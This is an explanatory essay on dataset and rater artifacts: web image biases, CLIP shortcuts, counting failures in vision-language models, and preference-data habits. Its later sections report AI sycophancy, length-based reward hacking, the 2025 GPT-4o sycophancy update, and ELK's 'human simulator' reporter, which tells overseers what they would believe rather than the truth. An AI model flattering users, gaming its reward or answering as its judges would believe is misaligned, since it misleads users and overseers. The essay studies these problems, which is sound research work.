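Pooling X-rays from a few hospitals can create misleading cues, but many people expect pooling data at web scale to remove them. They reason that a dataset artifact comes from one collection process, while the web holds the work of millions of people who wrote and photographed things for different reasons. Those people's quirks should mostly cancel out, so any pattern that still helps compress that much data should be a pattern in the world.

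### How quirks cancel

Suppose many websites each publish equal numbers of cat and dog pictures and put borders around some of them. On each site, the border goes with one of the animals 90% of the time, but which animal is random. The rule "cat if there is a border, otherwise dog" is therefore right for 90% of the pictures on some sites and 10% on others. Suppose also that a rough rule based on the animal's shape is right 70% of the time on every site. The table shows how much each rule helps a learner that pools sites of equal size.

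| Sites pooled | Typical distance of the border rule from 50% | Bits per label saved by the border | Bits per label saved by the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 4 points | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.00005 | 0.12 |

The border is a better cue than the shape when the data come from one site, but when data from 100 sites are pooled, the border is nearly useless and a learner that compresses the pooled data will use the shape.

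As with Gardner and colleagues' writers, the quirks cancel only if they vary independently from one source to the next, and only if the learner can't tell the sites apart. Suppose it can recognise a site from its layout or logo, and that storing how to do so and which label the site's border predicts takes 100 bits. The border then saves 0.53 bits per label on that site, so by the crossover formula the stored rule saves more bits than it takes up after about 190 pictures. Adding new sites doesn't bring a rule closer to that threshold, because each site needs its own 100 bits and its own 190 pictures. Collecting more pictures from the same sites does, as with the source rule for sorting birds, so a larger crawl can make such cues more worth learning.

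### Whether models converge on one description of the world

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a general reason to expect learners to find the right patterns, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Most details of any part of the world make no difference to things far away. A box of gas can affect someone across the room through summary properties such as its temperature and pressure, but the path of a single molecule won't matter. Wentworth suggests that such summaries are mostly the concepts people already use, and that very different learners would arrive at roughly the same ones.

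This makes it likely that a model trained on the web will learn the concept "dog", which helps with almost any page about dogs. But the habits of people who post pictures are also part of the world and affect millions of pages, so a model could learn "what people bother to say about dogs" for the same reason. The hypothesis gives reason to expect that a model will learn some good concepts, but much less reason to expect that it will use them for every prediction.

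In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the related *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as neural networks grow and train on more data, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, pictures or something else. Part of their evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures most similar to it according to a vision network, and the ten captions most similar to its caption according to a language model. The score was the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common, and better language models scored higher.

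Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this test with far more pictures. A vision network and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures and 0.8% among 15 million. The lower figure is still far above chance, but two language models, or two vision networks, shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in collections of a million or more. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of items, the agreement between vision and language stayed steady as the collection grew.

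Their explanation is that neighbours in a small collection are only roughly similar. If it contains few cars, both networks will match a car with another car. In a larger collection, the vision network may match a car with one in the same pose, while the language model may match its caption with one about the same make. The two networks form similar broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so the gap wasn't just due to short captions leaving things out.

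The trend towards more agreement in better models is also in doubt. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge and found that agreement with the vision network levelled off in recent ones. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out that a network's size can itself inflate similarity scores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported that correcting for this largely removed the trend in several measures of overall similarity, while agreement about nearest neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods held about 1% of the items, so the remaining agreement is the same coarse kind.

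Close agreement between two models wouldn't show that they are right about the world, because both could have learned the same distortion. Koepke and colleagues remark that models trained on overlapping internet data should be expected to agree about categories anyway. Comparing models with something that didn't learn from the web would be more informative. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats brain activity as another projection of the same reality, and argues that if models are converging on a representation of that reality, the factors that make them more similar to each other should also make them more similar to brains.

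### What people leave out

Nearly all writers share some habits. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described one of them in 2013 as *reporting bias*. People mention what is worth mentioning, so how often they mention something is a poor guide to how often it happens. For example, "people murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe". Adding a thousand more newspapers increases both counts but leaves their ratio about the same.

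Surviving text is a selected sample of the world, because only some people are written about and only some of that writing is kept. Women were about half the population in both 1800 and 2000, but they were a much smaller share of the people written about in 1800. The date therefore helps predict a pronoun's gender in surviving text. Emily McMilin reported in 2022 that the language models BERT and RoBERTa had learned such correlations, since their guesses at a masked pronoun varied with the date or place in the sentence.

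Captions have the same problem. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that someone posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people in it. Caption writers also seldom mention that one thing is to the left of another, what happened before the picture, or what the picture doesn't show. The researchers searched LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web pictures, for words that could express these things, then checked samples by hand to see how often they did.

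They also tested models trained on these captions. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, has one network for pictures and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar representations. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with several possible captions and chooses the closest. The table compares a small and a large open version of CLIP with the best result from any model whose training data isn't public.

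| What the caption expresses | Share of LAION-2B captions | Small CLIP | Large CLIP | Guessing | Best model with undisclosed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 30.6% | 26.0% | 25% | 98.5% |
| Number | 1.7% | 43.4% | 60.0% | 11.1% | 92.3% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 25% | 64.7% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 50% | 97.0% |

The score for negation is below chance because three of the four captions wrongly say that an object is *not* what it is, while the correct one says that it is not something else. A model that ignores "not" will give higher scores to the three wrong captions, since they mention what is in the picture.

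Captions with negation are rare, but even at 0.1%, LAION-2B would contain about two million of them. A model gains little from them if it can nearly always match the right picture and caption without using the "not".

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues tested 32 versions of CLIP trained on 80 million, 400 million or two billion image-caption pairs. More data and larger networks hardly helped with position, negation or time. They did help with number, which captions mention most often of the four, though some of the test pictures for counting came from LAION, a source of the training data. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help, and accuracy on counting fell from 43.4% to 23.3%. These results suggest that people leave much the same things out of captions in every language.

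The omissions depend on what people think they are supposed to write. The researchers gave paid writers 100 photographs and varied the instructions. Under the instructions for COCO, an older captioning dataset, 2 of the 100 captions contained negation and 2 described an earlier or later event. When the instructions asked for these things, 52 captions contained negation and 44 referred to time. So people can easily express this information, but they habitually leave it out unless asked.

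The last column of the table shows that some of these failures have disappeared. Several models from 2024 were almost perfect on position, and the best did nearly as well on time. Nobody outside the companies knows whether scale or deliberate collection made the difference. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues found some evidence for deliberate collection. They trained an open model further on 26,000 examples, and its counting score was 50.7% when 6.9% of the examples involved counting and 54.4% when 39% did. That gain is small for such a large change in the data, so it doesn't explain scores above 90%.

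### Familiar objects with the wrong number of parts

People also photograph typical things much more often than odd ones, partly because most things are typical. Models that answer questions about pictures often count two legs on a peacock in a picture edited to give it three. This failure was striking in 2025 and persists in newer models.

| Test | Who answered | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct on altered pictures |
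|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1% | 19.5% |
| *CounterCount* | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| *CounterCount* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| *CounterCount* | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| *Vision Language Models are Biased* | Average of 5 models | 100% | 17.05% |

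*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also tested other subjects, and the effect of altering the pictures varied. On industrial pictures, GPT-5 scored 85.1% on the altered versions and 72.6% on the originals. On counting, 84.5% of its answers to altered pictures gave the correct number for an ordinary object.

In *CounterCount* (2026), Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues tested the newest models in the table on 554 pictures edited to change the number of some familiar part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels. They kept most of the numbers small so that counting would be easy. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did worse on the altered pictures than the best open ones, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). Larger models usually did better within a family, but every model scored well below its own result on ordinary pictures. Of the wrong answers, 77% gave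 the usual number of parts.

The rise from 17% to about 50% doesn't show how much newer models have improved, because the tests differed. Alzahrani and colleagues used different pictures and offered four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. They also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, but turning it on for four open models raised accuracy on the altered pictures by an average of only 3.8 points. Telling the models that some pictures had been altered and that they should count only what they saw added 4.3 points.

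Recent models can usually count ordinary objects correctly. On Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, updated in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% and GPT-6.2 Sol 88.3%. Such scores don't reliably predict how well a model handles altered objects, as Claude Sonnet 5's two scores show.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, had found the same pattern in five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On animals with an extra leg, the models' average accuracy was 2.12%. They also missed a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo. Across all subjects, 75.7% of the answers to altered pictures matched the expected wrong answer. Accuracy rose to 38.14% when the researchers removed or changed the background, which suggests that recognising the subject triggers the usual answer. The models' vision networks had still captured the number of legs,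 since a simple classifier could read it from their output with 95.26% accuracy.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested whether models can count the parts when the task is clearer. They put 16 worked examples in the prompt, with all answers equally common and, where possible, half the pictures altered. Qwen3-VL 235B, an open model, improved by 27.2 points on altered pictures across five tasks and by 2.9 on ordinary ones. Smaller versions gained much less. Counting lowered accuracy on ordinary animals by 6.3 points. Vo and colleagues had found that examples of altered objects didn't help the models they tested, some of which questioned the examples in their replies. The two studies used different models and different sets of examples, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

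These failures come from a pattern that holds in the world as well as in the dataset, so they are not dataset artifacts in the sense used so far. Peacocks have two legs, and a model that expects two has learned a real fact about animals. Relying on that fact is a shortcut when the task is to report what is in one particular picture. More web data can't be expected to discourage the shortcut, because the pattern holds in nearly all pictures on the web. If one animal in 10,000 has an unusual number of legs, a learner that always assumes the usual number needs only about 0.0015 extra bits per picture to mark the exceptions, plus a little to give the actual number when one occurs. A counting rule that took 5,000 bits to state would save that many bits only after more than three million pictures of animals. Models learn to count anyway, because counting helps with pictures of groups, but training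 does little to make them count legs.

### Backgrounds in CLIP

In early results, models trained on web data were better at recognising objects in unusual surroundings. CLIP did much better than models trained on ImageNet on altered versions of ImageNet's pictures, such as drawings. Its varied training data may have made it less dependent on any one cue, or its hundreds of millions of training pictures may have included the test pictures or close relatives of them. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP without the pictures most similar to the test pictures. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so overlap can't fully explain CLIP's advantage.

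Web training seems to weaken many visual shortcuts. *From What to How* (2025) found that spurious visual cues affected CLIP less than linear classifiers, and affected larger versions of CLIP even less. But CLIP had other weaknesses, some of which come from learning through captions. It handled ambiguous names, such as "crane", and text inside pictures worse than the linear classifiers did.

CLIP also relies on background cues of its own. For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. One version of CLIP recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. The table gives the average fall in accuracy from common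 to uncommon backgrounds, in percentage points.

| Image network | 400 million web pairs (LAION) | 2 billion web pairs (LAION) | 1 billion pairs, more strictly selected (DataComp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 16.1 |
| ViT-L/14, which is larger | 17.6 | 16.0 | 9.4 |

Five times as much data from the same kind of source made little difference. Half as much data, chosen more strictly, made a larger difference, as did a larger network. The largest network trained on the two billion pairs had a drop of 10.6 points. Here, stricter selection reduced reliance on a cue rather than creating it.

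The researchers kept an animal in the test only if the accuracy of one CLIP model, trained on the 400 million pairs, varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. This exaggerates the drop in accuracy for similar models. It also makes the comparison with ImageNet models unfair, because their smaller drop was measured on pictures that weren't chosen to fool them. Wang, Lin and colleagues make the opposite complaint about earlier tests, which used pictures chosen to fool ImageNet models and so made CLIP models look more robust.

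The background may not be the main reason for the fall either. People photograph a polar bear on grass from a different distance and angle than one on snow. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested cutting the object out of its surroundings, and the gap hardly changed for some CLIP models, staying at about 10 points in one and 6 in another. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes most of the fall to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species.

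Training on 400 million image-text pairs did not stop CLIP from relying on backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds, using the same birds against different backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds on water and 70.1% on land. CLIPpy, a modified model trained on 12 million pairs, was less sensitive to the change, but the two models differ in design as well as data, so this doesn't show that less data is better.

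### Logos, people and fish

A model can also learn a source's marks when no one has labelled its pictures for a task. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of two pictures made a network treat them as similar. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP relied on a logo in the bottom left corner, much as the Fisher vector model relied on the copyright tag under the horses. A classifier built on CLIP's representations distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy. When the researchers added the logo to every picture, accuracy fell to 80.5%.

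SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two other networks in the study, learn by matching different crops of the same picture. In pictures of trucks they used the truck itself, but in pictures of fish they responded to the people holding the fish and hardly at all to the fish. A person in the middle of a photograph usually appears in both crops, so a network can match them from the person alone. On a balanced set of pictures that all contained people, accuracy at telling kinds of fish apart fell from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins and from 86.2% to 84.2% for a network trained with labels.

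Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such effects come less from the data than from the way the networks learn. The cropping example supports this. The CLIP logo example is less clear, because the networks differed in their training pictures as well as in how they learned. Web captions often name a company, so the data contains a real link between logos and captions, and a method that learns to match pictures to captions does better by using it.

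### Narrow datasets after web training

Developers rarely use a web-trained model as is. They often train it further, or train a small classifier on its representations, using a dataset collected for one purpose. The way that dataset was collected can reintroduce artifacts.

Kauffmann and colleagues built such a classifier for COVID-19 on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. All 272 positive X-rays in their training set came from an online collection on GitHub, while 2,552 of the 2,720 negative ones came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifier's accuracies on positive and negative test films averaged 88.6%. It classified all the NIH films correctly but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative films from GitHub (40%). PubMedCLIP had treated films as similar because of the writing on them. Films with GitHub's kind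 of writing were mostly positive in the small training set, so the classifier learned to use that similarity.

So the web-trained model's representation made the cue easy to find, and the narrow dataset made it predictive. Further training can also make a model less robust. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared accuracy on pictures that contain the usual cues with accuracy on pictures that lack them. CLIP did better without the cues than its accuracy with them would suggest, but it lost much of that advantage after the researchers trained a final layer on ImageNet, even though they left the rest of its image network unchanged.

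Developers can sometimes remove a cue before they build anything on the model. Kauffmann and colleagues deleted the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. The truck classifier then scored 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% when the logo was added to every picture. They could do this because they had already found that CLIP was reading the logo.

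## Rater habits in preference data and what models learn about human values

After training chatbots on web data, developers usually train them further on a narrower set of *preference data*, which records which of two answers a person chose. They hope these choices will teach the model what people value. But raters have habits, just as SNLI's workers did, and learning those habits helps a model predict the choices. A *rater artifact* is a regularity in human preference labels that comes from how raters judge, not from the quality they are judging.

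### From choices to scores

A rater reads a prompt and two answers, usually both written by language models, and picks one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, use the standard formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(R(x, y₁)) / [exp(R(x, y₁)) + exp(R(x, y₂))]

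Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and R is the score. The probability that an answer is chosen depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. An answer that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which also minimizes the number of bits needed to encode them. Without a model, each choice takes 1 bit. If the model scores one answer 2 points higher than the other, the choice takes 0.18 bits when the rater picked the higher-scored answer and 3.07 bits when she picked the other.

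The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot drifts from its starting point. But the reward model is now scoring answers that no rater has seen, and training favours anything that raises the score, so even a habit that only slightly predicts the raters' choices can change the chatbot a great deal.

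### Formatting, refusals and confident tone

Most studies of rater habits start with a suspected habit, such as favoring longer answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead searched the data for habits with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the difference between two answers using a few features from a learned list. Each dataset had its own list of 32 features, of which about four applied to a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

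They studied seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. The table gives some of the effects in percentage points.

| Dataset | Who chose | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to a public site that compares chatbots | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | | Refuses the request | −31 |
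| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, for the AI company Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | People discussing contentious topics | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Reddit users | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

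Movva and colleagues point out that the features are correlated with the choices but may not have caused them. A reward model can learn the features either way. A simple model using only these features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

Some habits conflict between datasets, as with flippant jokes, which help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, which may cancel out some habits, but a model could also learn which habit goes with which kind of prompt.

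The sustainability result shows how an artifact can arise even when every rater judges sensibly. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because about three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers had told the model that wrote the answers to express diverse values, and it brought up sustainability where the topic wasn't relevant to the prompt. Raters probably disliked the irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to mark down sustainability itself, including in answers to people who asked about it.

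The dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF is consistent with an earlier experiment. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated answers that varied in how assertive and complex they were. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted how they marked errors. Overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. This habit may have limits, since people in PRISM preferred a neutral tone when discussing subjects such as abortion.

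*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) offers another way to find such habits. It derives written principles from preference data so that people can read them and look for biases. Movva and colleagues report that their own method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the LMArena users' dislike of refusals, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed.

### Agreement with the user

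*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it shouldn't. A common explanation is that raters like being agreed with. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three datasets, including Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). A language model scored how far each answer endorsed the user's claims and judged whether each claim was valid. On 299 examples, its sycophancy labels matched the human majority 92% of the time.

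The last column of the table shows how many bits per label a learner would save if its only information were which answer was more agreeable.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Bits saved per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 0.013 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 0.011 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 0.0005 |

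The preference for agreeable answers is small, and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, as when the user has made a correct factual claim. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters teach models to flatter. They add, however, that a model could learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where agreement was right.

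Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found a larger role for human judgement. They used 23 features to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF preference dataset. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

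"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" compared sycophantic and truthful replies to 266 misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2, an assistant from 2023, preferred a convincing sycophantic reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the user's mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the misconceptions, so flattery can't explain their choices. They had no internet access and couldn't always tell which reply was true.

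Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

### Length

Singhal and colleagues studied answer length in three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to general questions, and Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes. RLCD's builders generated its better and worse answers automatically, without raters. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, then used each reward model to train a language model with 7 billion parameters.

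| Dataset | Longer answer wins | Bits saved per label by length | Correlation of score with length | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.009 | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.027 | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.050 | 0.67 | 27% |

In WebGPT, the longer answer won only slightly more often than chance, but the scores depended on length more than in either of the other datasets. Over WebGPT's 19,600 pairs, the length rule saves about 184 bits, enough to offset the few bits needed to state the rule. Reinforcement learning then raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and nearly all of the rise in reward came from the extra length.

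The reward models were unsure about most pairs. Their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed response length. This fits the tendency of networks to rely on cues that are easy to extract, even ones that predict little.

A reward that measured only length worked nearly as well as the learned one. On WebGPT, a model trained with the length reward beat the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with the learned reward. However, language models standing in for human annotators judged the answers, and they may favour length too.

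Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones had mixed effects. On Stack, it removed the correlation with length and led to better answers. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length stayed at 0.62.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

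The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A small change in weights can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of *w* and the primary signal 1 − *w*, the flattering answer gets the higher total when *w* exceeds one third. OpenAI didn't publish the real weights, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

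Before release, the new version did well in evaluations on prepared datasets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on users' preferences between answers, so it was close to an i.i.d. test, which a model that had learned users' habits would pass.

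In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy a flattering answer but later regret the decision it encouraged.

### Habits that raters would disown

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could align with, including instructions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences and values. Revealed preferences are those people show in their choices, while ideal preferences are roughly those they would have if well informed and thinking clearly. A rater artifact is easiest to recognise where these two kinds of preference differ. One test is to tell the rater what influenced her choice and see whether she changes it.

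No study has run this test on all the habits described here, so the last column of the table is a judgement.

| What raters favoured | What they might learn | Would they withdraw the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| A convincing answer that endorses a false claim | The claim is false | Usually |
| A confident answer over a hedged one | The confident answer was wrong | Usually |
| A longer answer | The extra text added nothing | Often, but extra text can also be useful |
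| Lists over paragraphs | The two said the same thing | Probably not |
| A harmful answer over a refusal | The request was dangerous | Many would not |

Whether to use lists or paragraphs is a matter of taste. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs, against a general trend toward lists. When raters differ only in taste, a developer can give each user the style they like.

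The preference against refusals is a different kind of problem, because many LMArena users wanted the harmful content and would still want it after reflection. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 pairs where this preference was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores stayed about the same. Reversing the labels may be the right decision, but it replaced the raters' standard with the developers' and did not correct an error by the raters.

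Raters may also need help noticing their own habits. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

### Modelling the good or modelling the rater

A reward model could learn which answers are good or which answers raters approve of. Either would lead it to give the same scores wherever raters judge correctly, so the only way to tell which one it learned is to look at answers that raters misjudged.

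Suppose raters pick the better answer in 96% of comparisons, and their errors are predictable. They might, for example, choose the more confident answer whenever the facts are obscure. A model of the good treats the errors as noise and gives the better answer a probability of 0.96. It uses

0.96 × 0.059 + 0.04 × 4.644 ≈ 0.24 bits per label

A model of the raters includes the habit, so it predicts every choice and needs no bits to correct its predictions. If the habit takes 2,000 extra bits to state, then by the crossover formula the switch to this model comes at 2,000 / 0.242, or about 8,250 labels. WebGPT has more than twice that many.

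The result changes with the kind of error:

| What raters do | Bits per label, model of the good | Bits per label, model of the raters | Labels before the model of the raters is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Err predictably on 4% | 0.242 | 0 | 8,250 |
| Split evenly on a recognisable 4%, and are right on the rest | 0.141 | 0.040 | 19,700 |
| Err at random on 4% | 0.242 | 0.242 | Never |
| Err predictably on 1%, after getting help | 0.081 | 0 | 24,800 |

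If raters disagree, a model of the raters has less to predict, so it needs more labels before its better predictions justify its added complexity. If they err at random, no number of labels is enough. Having several people judge each pair makes random errors rarer. If five raters each err independently on 4% of pairs, their majority is wrong on about 0.06%. But if a shared habit makes all five wrong on the same 4% of pairs, the majority is wrong on those pairs too.

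Giving raters help, such as time to check facts, removes some of their errors. The remaining errors are still predictable, so a large enough dataset still favours the model of the raters, but in this example it takes three times as many labels. They may also be subtler. If describing these errors took 6,000 bits instead of 2,000, the dataset would need about 74,000 labels to favour that model.

The example assumes that every comparison has a better answer and that the errors depend on something visible in the prompt and the answers. If each rater has different habits, a learner has to recognise the rater to use them, and it must encode each rater's habits separately, as it does the quirks of separate websites. The example also assumes that the learner picks the shortest description. Real networks do this only roughly, and the length results suggest that they can exaggerate a habit that is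 easy to learn.

The 4% also describes only the pairs that raters saw. Training on the scores rewards a chatbot for producing more answers of the kind that raters misjudge, so the errors could be much more common among its answers than in the data.

### Wentworth's "Alignment By Default"

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, has argued that a model might learn the good anyway. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) asks whether ordinary methods of training could produce an AI system that pursues human values without any special technique. The argument has five steps:

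1. Any model that predicts the world well enough contains human values in some form, because they affect what people do. But in a simulation of every molecule in a person, nobody could point to the part that represents values. Predictive power alone therefore doesn't define them.
2. The same is true of trees, yet trained networks often represent trees simply, for example by the activity of one neuron. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction.
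3. Human values are part of another natural abstraction, "human". He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict will represent them simply.
4. Any data about what people want is only a proxy for what they value, because some process had to collect it.
5. A system trained further on noisy data of this kind could score well by using the representation of values it already has. If the data is noisy enough, it may never find that modelling the collection process would score better.

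Wentworth gives the last step a 10–20% chance if the third holds. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%. His overall estimate is about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

He describes the fifth step as hitting a window that may not exist. The data must be good enough to favour the representation of values over cruder rules, but not so good that it reveals how people collected it. In the rater example, the window closes at 8,250 labels.

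Pretraining may narrow this window. Wentworth assumes that a pretrained model already represents human values, so further training only has to select that representation. But a model trained on the web has also read a lot about what people approve of, praise and fall for, so it may already represent rater approval too. Suppose selecting "what is good" takes 50 bits and selecting "what raters approve" takes 100. The difference is then 50 bits instead of 2,000, and the window closes after about 200 labels.

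This objection is serious because a good predictor needs to represent what people say about values as well as the values themselves, and ratings are one way people say it. The best reply, in the third row of the table, is that the window never closes if the errors are random. For this purpose, labels with many unrelated mistakes could be better than labels with a few shared ones, though training on very noisy labels would take longer to favour the good over cruder rules.

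Wentworth also expects developers to try many training objectives and keep those that seem to work. That might lead them to a good one, but he says the main danger is that the process selects systems that appear to do what people want. The same problem arises here with human testers instead of raters. OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o is a small example.

### Answering truthfully or answering as the judge would

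The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, studied the same problem with questions of fact. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine regardless of what happened. In the standard example, a thief steals a diamond from a vault but leaves the camera showing it in place.

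The predictor's internal calculations may still contain the information that the diamond is gone, since it needs that information to predict other things. The researchers therefore want to train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions by reading the predictor's internal state. They train it on cases where people can work out the answer. Two quite different reporters would do perfectly on such cases:

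- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor's state represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as the answer.

The two reporters disagree only when the video misleads people, which is when someone needs the truth. If every training answer is correct, both reporters fit the labels perfectly, so the choice between them depends on which is simpler to state, and more data of the same kind can't change it. If people got some training answers wrong in predictable ways, the human simulator fits the labels better.

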